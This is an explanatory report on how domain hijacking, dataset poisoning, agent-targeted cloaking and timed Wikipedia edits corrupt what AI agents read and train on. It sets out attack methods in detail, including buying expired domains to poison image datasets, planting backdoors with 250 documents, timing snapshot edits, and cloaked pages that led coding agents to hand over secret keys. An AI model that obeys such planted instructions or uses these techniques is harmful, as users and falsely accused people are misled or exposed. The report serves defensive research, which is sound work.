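In December 2023 Scopus removed the homepage links of every journal it covers, including genuine ones. Thomas Jefferson University's *Scopus Addresses Hijacked Journal Sites* advises readers to use the links for individual articles instead. These use digital object identifiers (DOIs), permanent codes that lead to wherever the publisher now keeps each paper. An agent could also look up a paper by its DOI rather than trust the journal's domain. That would have helped with a journal such as *Linguistica Antverpiensia*,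 which moved. This method can still fail because impostors sometimes register genuine DOIs of their own. Abalkina recommends checking the publisher's name against the records of Crossref, an organisation that registers DOIs, or against the international register of journal serial numbers.

The papers remained after the links were removed, and Abalkina later found that hijacked journals were still getting new ones into Scopus. Papers also spread from Scopus to other databases. She found hundreds of papers from hijacked journals in the World Health Organization's library of COVID-19 research, which took its contents from databases that researchers normally trust. The library held more than 318,000 papers, so the hijacked share was well under 1%. Still, an agent could reach one of those papers through the library without visiting a hijacked domain.

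Hijacked journals are more worrying for AI agents than the gambling sites in the previous section, because they have to look like real journals to make money. Their publishers want the authors' fees and may not care whether the papers are true. Some of the papers could be sound, but nobody has reviewed them, so an agent would be wrong to give them extra weight because of the journal's name.

Impostors mostly choose niche, print-only and local-language journals, and journals that have closed. Large publishers have lawyers, and Abalkina told Retraction Watch that Springer is quite effective at getting impostors' sites closed (it rescued the *Journal of Academic Ethics*, for example). The five medical journals on the health agent's list would probably be safe if they came from big publishers. But a developer who copied several thousand journal addresses from a database would very likely include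 some that had changed hands.

### News sites refilled by machine

The *Ashland Daily Tidings* was a newspaper in southern Oregon, founded in 1876. Its owner, Rosebud Media, closed it in January 2023, and its domain became inactive. Almost immediately, a website with the paper's name reappeared, with eight listed contributors and a steady supply of local stories. *AI slop is already invading Oregon’s local journalism* (Haas, 2024), an Oregon Public Broadcasting investigation, found that none of the eight was a reporter working in the area.

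Several were real journalists whose names or pictures the operators had stolen. Joe Minihane, a British travel writer, supposedly covered more than 1,200 miles of Oregon for ten stories in his first month. He had been to the state once, on holiday in Portland. He had lost his own website earlier in 2024, when he didn't pay to renew the domain. The new holder filled it with praise for his writing and links to a service that sells essays to school students.

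How the operators got the newspaper's domain is less certain. Haas suspects they took it after it lapsed, as someone had done with Minihane's. According to the website, a company called Difference Media bought the paper in 2021, but an official there had never heard of the *Tidings* and said the company owned no newspapers. The former owner's lawyers thought the operators were outside the United States, probably in China.

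The operators took much of the site's news from local outlets, apparently used AI to reword it, and published it under new headlines. The quotations and facts closely matched the originals, so an agent that read these stories might give a correct answer but credit it to a newspaper that no longer existed. That would be much less harmful than repeating invented medical advice, but the operators could have changed a fact as easily as a headline, and there was no editor to correct it.

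Bert Etling, a former *Tidings* editor who now runs the rival site Ashland.news, noticed the imitation soon after it appeared because his reporters' work kept turning up on it. His discovery did little to stop it. The OPB investigation came out nearly two years after the newspaper closed. While Haas was contacting the listed contributors, more than half of them vanished from the staff page and other names replaced theirs on the stories. Google removed its advertisements from some pages but not from the main one. The old owner decided that a lawsuit would cost too much and probably never find the culprits. *The case of the zombie newspaper in Southern Oregon* (Chávez and Haas, 2025) reported in January that new articles were still appearing almost every day.

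Something similar happened to The Hairpin, a women's interest blog that closed in 2018. It never had a huge audience, but several of its writers and editors became well known, as the Wired journalist Kate Knibbs explains in WNYC Studios' *Meet the Serbian DJ Running an AI Clickbait Business*. The owners did not renew the domain, and Nebojša Vujinović Vujo, a Serbian DJ, bought it. According to Best of AI, a site that summarises AI news, he owns more than 2,000 websites and says AI wrote most of The Hairpin's new posts.

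Some of the blog's original articles also reappeared, although Vujo had not bought the rights to them. A founder of the network that had published the blog sent him a letter but got no explanation of where he had found them. Old articles make a takeover harder to spot. A developer who checked the site by opening a few familiar ones would have found them in their usual place and might have concluded that nothing had changed.

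A news site can also change hands without its domain expiring. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes how Brown Brothers Media bought legitimate news sites and filled them with AI-written articles under the names of invented writers. The brothers said their sites received 50 million page views a month. The date check from the previous section could easily miss a sale like this. Publicity stopped the company, at least for the time being. The brothers halted publication less than two weeks after the investigation appeared in September 2026, according to *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026).

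Takeovers of this kind are still happening. In July 2026, *Someone Has Brought Cambridge Analytica Back as a Zombie Slop Farm* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported AI-written articles at the old address of Cambridge Analytica, the political consulting firm that collapsed after a scandal over Facebook users' data. Few developers would allowlist that domain, but news articles and reference works have linked to it for years, and an agent following those links would now reach the new owner's site.

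### Wikipedia's usurped links

Wikipedia has the same problem on a larger scale, because its articles cite millions of outside pages and the links stay in place when a domain changes owner. Its editors call a link *usurped* when someone else has taken over the address and uses it for something unrelated. For example, a new operator turned canoe.ca, a former Canadian news site, into a gambling site. Editors had cited it because they trusted the news site, and their footnotes still linked to the address after the change.

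Repairing a usurped link takes three steps:

1. An editor looks in a web archive for a copy of the cited page from before the takeover.
2. The editor adds the archived copy's address and date to the citation.
3. The editor sets the citation's link status to "usurped".

Wikipedia then links the citation to the archived copy and removes the working link to the live site, but a citation with an ordinary dead link still shows the original address alongside the archived one. If hundreds of articles cite the same domain, editors can ask for a bot to change all the citations at once.

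The repair protects people who read the finished article, but it protects agents less reliably. The old address stays in the article's underlying code because the citation still needs it. A program that collects every web address from the code would pick up the gambling site along with the archived copy, unless its developer had programmed it to check the link status. The repair also depends on the archive, and a new owner can sometimes interfere with archived copies, as the later section on snapshots explains.

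Editors have to notice the takeover before they can do any of this. Anyone who clicks on a footnote and lands on a gambling site will notice immediately. A site like the imitation *Tidings* would be much harder to catch because it has the right name and carries local news. The label is therefore most useful against the crudest takeovers.

If Wikipedia's editors have marked a domain as usurped, an agent's developer has a strong reason to suspend it from the allowlist until someone has looked at it. The absence of a mark is very little evidence that a domain is safe, because many domains on a typical allowlist will have few citations in Wikipedia, and editors may not have checked those.

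### A lapsed domain inside other companies' pages

The *Tidings* and The Hairpin lost their own addresses, but a site can also lose control of part of its pages while keeping its address, as happened in the malware case from Infoblox in the previous section. The domain an attacker registered in February 2026 had belonged to a marketing company, which used it to supply files for other companies' web pages, a service called *content delivery*. Major media sites still had code in their pages that made each visitor's browser fetch a file from that domain.

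Readers had trusted the media sites, which had trusted the marketing company's domain. Neither the sites nor their readers had any obvious reason to check the domain again. While nobody owned the domain, the old code's request to it failed and the rest of the page loaded normally. A media company can end the danger by deleting that code, but only if it knows the code is there.

Many fetching tools would not have passed the attacker's file to the model, because they download a page's text and ignore the code that loads files from elsewhere. An agent that operates a real browser does run that code. If its allowlist applies to every request the browser makes, the list will block the marketing company's domain, unless a developer added the domain so that pages would display properly. If the list applies only to the page's address, the attacker's file will load inside an approved news site. Developers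 of browser agents should therefore find out which requests their list covers.

### Whether hijacked domains have misled AI agents

There is strong evidence that lists keep domains after they have been hijacked. Salesforce had an expired domain on a security allowlist, and both Scopus and Clarivate linked to journals that impostors had taken over. These large companies had good reason to keep their lists accurate, so a small developer's list of trusted sites, with nobody assigned to maintain it, is unlikely to do much better.

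There is far less evidence about how agents treat hijacked domains. News coverage up to early December 2026 does not appear to contain any measured case of an AI system citing one in an answer. Such cases may well have occurred unnoticed, since a citation to the *Ashland Daily Tidings* looks the same whether or not the newspaper still exists, so only a user who knew about the takeover would recognise the mistake.

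The closest measurement covers sites that imitated local news from the start, rather than trusted sites that changed hands. In October 2026 the American broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive US House races. ChatGPT cited a network of these imitation sites in 19 of its answers, or about half, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate. When asked which candidates in the district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed him first and linked to the Beacon. NPR could not find out who ran the sites.

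An allowlist of established newspapers would have blocked the Beacon, which had no track record, but a developer who drew up the list before 2023 would have let the *Tidings* through. If ChatGPT will cite a site with 16 articles and no reputation, a similar agent seems likely to cite a hijacked newspaper with a familiar name and almost 150 years of history.

NPR's figure of one half is not a good estimate for hijacked sites in general. NPR asked about local candidates, on whom there may be few detailed articles, and the network had written the kind of article that would answer NPR's questions. A hijacked journal would have to compete with thousands of other possible sources on a question about vaccines.

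The Hijacked Journal Checker lists hundreds of impostor journals, and the takeover dates of some, such as the *Russian Law Journal*, are known to within a few weeks. Researchers could measure the risk by asking several agents questions that the impostors' papers seem to answer, once with an open search and once with an allowlist that includes the old domains. They could then count how often each agent cites a paper published after the takeover. If agents cited these papers more often with the allowlist, it would be making them less reliable on the sources it was supposed to guarantee.

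## Split-view poisoning, where the page checked differs from the page read

The imitation newspaper and the hijacked journals misled people who trusted an address because of what it used to contain. In *split-view poisoning*, the content at an address changes between the first check and a later fetch, which can corrupt AI training data in much the same way.

Image datasets are the standard example, because many of them list the web addresses of images instead of storing the images. LAION-5B, for instance, lists five billion addresses, each with a caption. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing copies can raise copyright and privacy problems. So the *curator* (the person or group who compiles the dataset) publishes only the list, and each user downloads the images from the original websites.

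### Why the attacker doesn't need to know the timing

Suppose a curator finds a photo on a gardening blog and records its address in a dataset with the caption "sunflower in bloom". The blog's domain later expires, and a buyer puts a picture of a stop sign at the same address. Anyone who downloads the dataset after that gets a stop sign with the sunflower caption. A model that trains on enough of these pairs may start to label stop signs as sunflowers.

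Let *x*(*t*) be the content an address serves at time *t*. At t0 the curator sees *x*(t0) and records the address with a label *c*. At t1 a user fetches the address, receives *x*(t1), and trains a model on the pair (*x*(t1), *c*). The label describes *x*(t0), so it fits *x*(t1) only if the two are the same or nearly so. The user cannot check this from the list unless the curator also recorded a cryptographic hash of the original file.

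The attacker doesn't have to know when t1 will be. If they take control of the domain at time *s*, everyone who fetches from it after *s* gets the attacker's content for as long as the attacker keeps the domain. By contrast, vandalism of a Wikipedia article may last only minutes.

The attacker can't change the captions or add addresses, because the curator has already published the list. They have to search it for captions that suit their purpose and belong to images on domains they can buy.

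### How much of a dataset $60 could buy

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues introduced the attack in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) and examined ten datasets to see whether anyone could carry it out. Three of the datasets pair photos of faces with people's names, and the other seven pair images with captions.

The researchers looked up every domain in each dataset from two data centres in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no DNS record. A domain with no record may still have an owner, so they counted it as *buyable* only if a registrar was also offering it in August 2022. They left out domains that speculators already owned, since buying those is often slow and expensive.

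They then ranked the buyable domains by how many images each dollar would buy and calculated how much of each dataset an attacker with $1,000 could control. The table gives the results for six of the ten datasets. The figures in the last two columns are minimums.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
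| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

Older datasets generally had a larger share of their images on expired domains, but new ones were vulnerable too. When the researchers checked COYO-700M on August 30, 2022, the day of its release, $1,000 would already have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images. The curators had spent nearly a year collecting the dataset, so some of the domains they visited early on had expired before they released the list.

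At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each dataset for no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that share is about 41,000 images.

Split-view poisoning works only if people still download the datasets. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset: the three that had hosted the most images and three chosen at random. They set up a server that recorded every request and returned an error instead of an image. It received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from web crawlers that had nothing to do with the datasets.

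The researchers counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests to them. By this strict test, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. The paper gives the recording period as twelve months in one place and six in another. The researchers posted a notice on each domain offering to return it to its former owner, but nobody contacted them.

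### Testing the attack on a model

Carlini and colleagues tested whether such a small share of the data could affect a model. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, left the captions unchanged, and trained an image-recognition model on it. They chose only images on domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. The replaced images made up 0.00025% of the dataset, a fortieth of the share that $60 would buy.

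They tried to make the model give a particular picture a wrong label of their choosing, which worked 60% of the time. They also tried to make a safety filter for the image generator Stable Diffusion classify a particular picture as sexually explicit or otherwise unsuitable, which worked more than 90% of the time. Each attack targeted one picture and was not meant to make the model worse in general.

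To look for signs that someone had already done this, the researchers also searched for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. In CC-3M, for which they had the original images, they found one such domain. A speculator had bought it and was answering every image request with an advertisement.

For LAION-400M, the researchers had only numerical summaries of the original images, so they compared those with summaries of the images later served at the same addresses. By August 2022, nine months after the earliest version they compared, 183 million images had changed at least slightly, about 45% of the dataset. They examined a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none appeared malicious. An attacker who altered a few images on a domain they did not examine could have escaped notice. But because websites so often replace, resize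 and remove images, a change in content is weak evidence of an attack.

### Fewer poisoned documents than expected

Six of the ten datasets adopted hashes after the researchers warned their maintainers. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes, and between 0.09% and 0.24% of their data came from expired domains.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of an attack depends far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. Earlier studies had measured poison as a share, often 0.1%. This made larger models look safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to plant more documents to reach the same share.

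The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then a string of random words or word fragments. The researchers wanted to create a *backdoor*, meaning that the model would behave normally until it saw the trigger and would then produce gibberish.

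The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and only 0.00016% of the largest's, because the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. If success depended mainly on that share, the attack should have weakened as the models grew.

This makes split-view poisoning look more practical, because one expired domain may have hosted hundreds of pages. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a related experiment, they found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and how far it has been trained,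 so 250 poisoned documents is unlikely to be the threshold for every model.

A poisoned page also has to get into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of this for text planted in public comment sections by simulating the planting on stored copies of web pages. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that remove low-quality pages. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of about 0.13% per page. At that rate, an attacker would have to target roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data.

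Someone who owns an expired domain doesn't need to find pages that accept comments, so their chances per page should be better, as long as a crawler still visits the domain. Even then, later training may weaken the effect. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, then trained them on clean instruction-following data. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that some backdoors survive clean later training and can affect an agent's actions, although the effect was much weaker when the share of poisoned text was very low.

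### The same gap in an allowlist

An allowlist is much like an image dataset without hashes. Each entry is a domain that someone implicitly labeled "trusted" at t0, but the agent reads whatever the domain serves at t1.

The gap is wider for an allowlist than for a dataset. A dataset gives the exact address of every image, but an allowlist entry normally covers a whole domain, including pages that nobody opened at t0 or that didn't exist yet, which have no earlier version to compare with. The attacker also has more freedom, because the new owner of a listed domain can write the entire page, while a poisoned image must work with a caption that someone else wrote.

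A single page matters far more to an agent than to a model in training. To poison a model in training, Carlini and colleagues needed 1,000 images and Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents. If an agent reads five pages before it answers a question, one altered page is a fifth of its evidence. The other four may contradict it, and a careful model may detect the conflict, but on an obscure subject the altered page could be the only one that gives an answer.

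Poisoning a page that an agent reads also takes effect much sooner than poisoning training data. Poisoned training data has no effect until someone has collected it, trained a model on it and released the model, which can take months. An agent can repeat a false statement seconds after it appears on a page, and the attacker can ask the agent a question to see whether the change worked. An attacker who poisons training data may never find out whether anyone used the files.

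Live reading is safer in other ways. A program that downloads a dataset fetches everything on the list, whereas an agent may never open the attacker's page. The damage is also easier to repair, because the agent's next answer can be right once someone corrects the page or removes the domain from the allowlist. A trained model keeps what it has learned until its developer retrains or replaces it.

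However, live reading can leave less evidence than downloading a dataset. People who download a dataset usually keep the files, so an investigator can examine them later, but an agent may keep only its answer and a link. If the attacker restores the original page the next day, anyone who follows the link will find that it doesn't support the answer and will probably conclude that the AI made a mistake.

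### When people and agents get different pages

Cloaking shows different versions of a page to different visitors at the same time, whereas split-view poisoning relies on the page changing over time, from *x*(t0) to *x*(t1). Because human visitors never see the altered version of a cloaked page, the attacker doesn't have to restore the original, and reopening the listed sites in an ordinary browser would not reveal the cloaking.

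The simplest way for a website to recognize an AI agent is to check the *User-Agent*, a line in each web request that names the software that sent it. ChatGPT's page fetcher, for example, identifies itself as ChatGPT-User. AI companies use such names so that websites can decide whether to admit their agents, but a website can also use the name to serve an agent a different page. Other clues include the request's network address and whether the visitor runs the page's code.

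Website owners have long used cloaking to fool search engines, but a person who clicked on the search result would see the real page and could notice the difference. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) points out that an agent's user normally sees only the answer, so nobody compares the two versions.

In October 2025, the AI security company SPLX tested this with a website for a fictional designer called Zerphina Quortane. Human visitors saw an ordinary portfolio, while AI visitors received a page that accused her of sabotaging products and listed invented failures and ethical violations. SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) reports that Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, and other AI tools repeated the accusations. Neither ChatGPT nor its rival Perplexity flagged a problem. Ivan Vlahov, one of the researchers,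 told CyberScoop that serving different content in this way is "very easy".

No other website could contradict the accusations, because the designer didn't exist. A real person with a published record would be harder to smear, although many people have only one or two pages about them online.

SPLX's other test had a better comparison. The researchers wrote a job advertisement, a set of criteria and five fictional résumés, each on its own page. For one candidate, Natalie Carter, the server gave AI visitors a version with grander job titles and more leadership experience. Atlas read the pages online and scored her 88 out of 100, the highest of the five. When the researchers gave the same model downloaded copies of the résumés shown to human visitors, she scored 26, the lowest.

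The other four candidates had the same scores both times, so the altered résumé almost certainly caused the change. SPLX describes only one job and one set of candidates, and it sells security testing for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in people taking the danger seriously. Still, the result is unsurprising, because the model had no reason to doubt a plausible résumé, and a human recruiter who read the same false version might also have ranked Carter first.

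*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes a "parallel-poisoned" web, in which sites serve AI agents pages that contain hostile instructions. Zychlinski, of the software company JFrog, built an internal test site with technical documentation. People could read it normally, but when the server recognised an AI agent, it sent a page that required the agent to prove its identity with a secret key from the user's computer before reading the documentation.

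Zychlinski tried the site with Cursor, an AI coding tool, running on Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack succeeded with all three models, which have since been replaced by newer ones. The test was small, with one site and one tool, and the paper doesn't report the number of attempts. But it shows that cloaking can do more than plant a false fact. An agent with access to private files may disclose them if the site's request seems justified.

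### A trusted magazine with a version for AI

Those sites existed only for research, but Time magazine, a plausible entry on many allowlists, now serves AI agents a different version of its pages. In June 2026 it began converting its pages into plain-text copies for AI systems, and it later added ads to the copies. According to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*, the first buyers included Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute. The ads are questions and answers about the advertiser, labeled as sponsored.

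In August, the software developer Vincent Schmalbach found that people visiting Time's website got the normal magazine page, while AI crawlers got a stripped-down copy containing advertisements that no human visitor would see (Schmalbach, 2026, *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*). The technology news site The Register repeated the test and got the same result, according to MarTech's *Time's AI-only ads may be marketing's next frontier*.

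Time's aims are commercial, and it spoke openly to Digiday about the advertisements. They are also labelled, so a careful model could ignore them. But they are meant to influence what AI systems tell people. "Maybe it's more important to influence the agent than even the human," said Jonah Goodhart, who runs Mobian, the company that makes the advertisements. Mobian puts the questions from each advertisement to AI search engines and measures how favourably the answers describe the brand. Digiday does not report whether the advertisements have changed any answers.

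Time is a difficult case for allowlist maintainers. The domain has not changed hands, nobody has hacked it, and the articles may be accurate. But a person who approved the site in a browser never saw the page the agent reads, and an agent that overlooks the label could pass on a bank's marketing as Time's journalism.

### How common cloaking is

In October 2026 Chen and colleagues compared what popular websites serve to browsers and to AI agents. A list of the 10,000 most popular domains gave them 4,705 distinct sites they could test. They requested each page as Chrome and under 15 other names, including those of several AI agents. Most of the requests differed only in the name, so any consistent difference in the pages served had to come from the name.

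Web pages also change on their own, for instance when a headline or advertisement rotates. The researchers therefore requested each page as Chrome three times, at the start, at the end and at a random point in between. They counted a page as altered only if the version for the AI agent differed from the browser copies by more than those copies normally differed from one another. This method wrongly flagged about 0.9% of sites, whereas simply comparing two copies would have wrongly flagged 7.2%.

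About 74% of sites gave ChatGPT-User the same page as the browser, 5% gave it an altered page, and 21% refused it. Most of the alterations had little to do with AI. A bot with an invented name also got altered pages on 2.9% of sites, often because the site sends a simpler layout to anything that isn't a browser.

Text that only AI agents could see was much rarer. In a manual review, Chen and colleagues found four sites that addressed AI systems in text missing from the browser's copy. Two were technical documentation for coding agents, and another had an introduction for AI readers. The fourth was a major news publisher whose AI version carried a bank's sponsored text. The researchers link this case to Schmalbach's report on Time. None of the four resembled SPLX's smear or Zychlinski's request for a secret key.

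The true number could be higher. Chen and colleagues sent requests under the names of AI agents but could not send them from the AI companies' own network addresses. A careful attacker could check the address and show the altered page only to the real agent. The researchers also had Anthropic's real page fetcher request 326 pages, but that is a small sample from one company. The survey covered a single week, so it could have missed an attacker who turned cloaking on for only a few hours.

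Refusals are a more ordinary problem. Many seem to be a defence against impostors, because Anthropic's real fetcher received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to the researchers' imitation of it. If a listed site refuses an agent, the agent has to rely on the other listed sites, and the user may not realise that a source is missing. When Chen and colleagues gave models the refusal page instead of the real one, nearly all the answers changed in ways that would matter to a user. Where sites had removed text from the AI version of a page, the share of pages with changed answers was 61 to 78 percentage points higher than when models were given two browser copies.

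Chen and colleagues recommend that AI search services also fetch pages as a browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. The maintainer of an allowlist could do the same for listed sites, using at least two browser copies to allow for ordinary changes. Saving the text the agent received would also help, because a later visit in a browser may not reproduce it.

This comparison would have found the advertisements in Time's pages, but it would have missed the change to the CDC's page on vaccines and autism. The CDC changed that page for everyone, so the browser's and agent's copies would have matched. To detect the change, the developer would have needed a copy of the page from October 2025, when the developer approved the site.

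## Edits timed to enter a Wikipedia snapshot

A stored copy of a web page preserves what the page said when it was copied, including any error that editors removed a few minutes later. An attacker can exploit this by adding false text to a Wikipedia article just before the next snapshot is due, an attack called frontrunning poisoning.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, regularly publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, called *dumps*. It forbids programs from crawling the live site for the same text, according to Carlini and colleagues, so model builders generally train on the dumps. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model from Google. The chipmaker NVIDIA offers a tool that downloads the dumps and turns them into clean training text. Wikimedia's download page also links to Kiwix files,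 which let people read Wikipedia offline.

An error can spread further through databases built from the snapshots. DBpedia extracts facts from Wikipedia so that people can ask questions such as "which politicians were gang members?" One well-timed edit could add an innocent person to the answer. Such databases may update even less often than the snapshots, so the error could last for months after editors had corrected the article. Some collections of test questions for AI models store a database query in place of each answer, so a false entry in the database can change the answer that the test counts as correct.

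Old snapshots also stay in use. Kamali complained in *Introducing Wikipedia Monthly* (July 2025) that the official Wikipedia dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, still dated from 2023. An error in that copy would have reached new users for well over a year.

Let *e* be the time of the harmful edit, *t_i* the time when the snapshot program copies article *i*, and Δ the edit's reversion time, meaning how long it stands before someone undoes it. The snapshot captures the edit if

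*t_i* − Δ < *e* < *t_i*

If the snapshot program copies an article at noon and editors need 20 minutes to undo the edit, the attacker has to make it between 11:40 and noon. The attacker therefore has to predict when the program will copy the article, unlike the buyer of an expired domain, who can wait.

### Predicting when the program will reach an article

Carlini and colleagues studied timed edits in the same 2023 paper as the image datasets. At the time, Wikimedia made two snapshots of English Wikipedia a month, and each took nearly a day. Every article has a number, and older articles have lower numbers. The snapshot system divided the numbered list into blocks and assigned each block to a *worker*, a program that copied its articles in order. The workers ran at the same time. Wikimedia's *Data dumps/FAQ* lists 27 workers for English Wikipedia, a number chosen because some jobs failed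 when 32 ran at once.

The workers took so long that a snapshot could include an afternoon edit to one article and miss a morning edit to another. An attacker who knew only when the run started could therefore be wrong by most of a day about when a particular article would be copied.

Wikimedia published live progress reports, so the start of each run was public. It did not publish the copying time of each article, but it did publish the time of every edit, and the researchers used those times to reconstruct the previous run:

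1. For each article, they found the last edit that the snapshot included and the first edit that it missed. The worker must have copied the article between those two edits, but they were often several days apart.
2. They narrowed the gap by looking at other articles in the same block. If the snapshot included a 9:20 edit to an earlier article, the worker reached all later articles after 9:20. If it missed a 10:10 edit to a later article, the worker reached all earlier ones before 10:10.
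3. They fitted a straight line to these intervals for each worker and read an estimated time for each article off the line.
4. They assumed that the next run would take equally long to reach the article.

The last step gives the formula

*t_i* ≈ *t_start* + (*t_i,prev* − *t_start,prev*)

where *t_start* is the time when the new run begins and "prev" marks the times from the previous run.

The straight-line estimate of when the previous snapshot run copied an article was off by at most 27 minutes on average. Using that estimate to predict the next run usually added an error of no more than about 30 minutes. Runs also tended to get slightly faster, so workers often reached an article a little earlier than predicted. The researchers thought an attacker could predict the copying time to within an hour on average.

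### How long harmful edits last

Whether an hour is close enough depends on how quickly editors respond. Carlini and colleagues collected all edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and found reversions by searching the edit comments for phrases editors often use when they undo something. They assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it, and measured the time between the two.

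| Time since the edit | Share of undone edits still standing |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | About 50% |
| 30 minutes | About 35% |
| 1 hour | About 32% |
| 1 day | About 10% |

The median reversion time is therefore about five minutes, but the researchers give a mean of 2.5 hours. A few very slow reversions can raise the mean this far above the median. Of 100 undone edits that follow the table, the fastest 50 would stand for a total of about four hours at most, while the slowest ten would stand for a total of at least 240 hours. People can therefore truthfully say that Wikipedia corrects most vandalism almost at once or that bad text stays up for hours, depending on which average they quote.

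If the percentages are right, the mean should be above 2.6 hours rather than 2.5. Out of every 100 edits, the slowest ten contribute at least 240 hours, and the 22 that lasted between an hour and a day contribute at least 22 more. Rounding could explain the difference, or the average may leave out some of the slowest reversions.

The share of edits that survive until the copying time matters more to an attacker than either average. About a third of edits last an hour, and nearly all of those that last half an hour also last the full hour, so predicting the copying time to within 30 minutes would be hardly more useful than predicting it to within an hour. To do much better, the attacker would have to predict it to within a few minutes.

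### Editing too early or too late

An attacker who waits until the predicted copying time may find that the worker has already copied the article, but editing much earlier gives volunteers more time to undo the change. Carlini and colleagues represented this choice with an adjustment *a*, which makes every edit earlier or later than its predicted copying time by the same amount. They then estimated the share of edits that a snapshot would capture.

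They could not know the exact copying time even afterwards, so they used the earliest and latest times consistent with the edit records, *t_low* and *t_high*. For one article, the estimate is

capture = (chance that the edit survives until *t_high*) × (1 if the edit comes no later than *t_low*, otherwise 0)

The share captured, *A*(*a*), is the average of this number over all articles. This estimate is conservative because it counts an edit only if it was made before the earliest time the article could have been copied and survived until the latest. Many of the edits it excludes would have entered the snapshot.

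In an example with invented times, the previous run began at midnight, and the researchers estimate that a worker reached a particular article at 9:40. The new run begins at 2:00, so they predict that a worker will copy the article at 11:40. The edit records later show that the worker reached it between 11:05 and 11:45.

- **An edit at 11:40** counts as a failure because it comes after 11:05, although the worker might have arrived at 11:43 and captured it.
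- **An edit at 10:45** comes early enough and has to survive until 11:45. About 32% of edits last an hour, so this article adds 0.32 to the total.
- **An edit at 8:45** has to survive for three hours. It is in no danger of being late, but its chance of survival is lower than 32%.

For this article, 10:45 is the best of the three times. But the researchers used the same value of *a* for every article, and an adjustment that suits one may be too small or too large for another, especially where the edit records leave a wide gap between *t_low* and *t_high*.

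### What the study found, in English and other languages

With the best value of *a*, a snapshot of English Wikipedia would have captured 6.5% of the edits. Carlini and colleagues take this to mean that an attacker could poison 6.5% of articles, though they don't expect anyone to do it on that scale. The calculation ignores Wikipedia's limits on how fast people can edit and its bans on vandals' IP addresses.

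A smaller attack would face the same defences. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, language models learned a hidden trigger from 250 poisoned documents. At a capture rate of 6.5%, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits during one run to get that many into a snapshot, and editors would very probably notice thousands of similar changes in a day. A false claim about one person is a more realistic aim because it takes only one captured edit, and the attacker can restore the claim if someone removes it. The 6.5% rate doesn't include these repeated attempts, since it assumes only one per article.

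The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages in Wiki-40B, a dataset often used to train multilingual models. The capture rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so their copying times are easier to predict.

Even the Wikipedias with the lowest rates may be vulnerable. People edit some small editions, such as the Slovak and Slovenian ones, so rarely that the records leave wide gaps between the earliest and latest times a page could have been copied. The cautious formula then gives a very low rate, even though a bad edit may go unnoticed on a page with few editors.

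A high capture rate is more serious in other languages than in English, because there is often less other text to train on. Google trained a multilingual version of BERT entirely on the 104 largest Wikipedias. A false statement in a small language would make up a larger share of such a model's training text on a subject than it would in English.

### Why nobody tested it with real edits

The researchers worked only from public records and made no edits to Wikipedia. Adding false statements and checking which ones entered the snapshot would have been the most direct test, but they thought this would be unethical because it would harm Wikipedia's editors. Before publishing, they told researchers at Wikimedia about the attack, and Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness.

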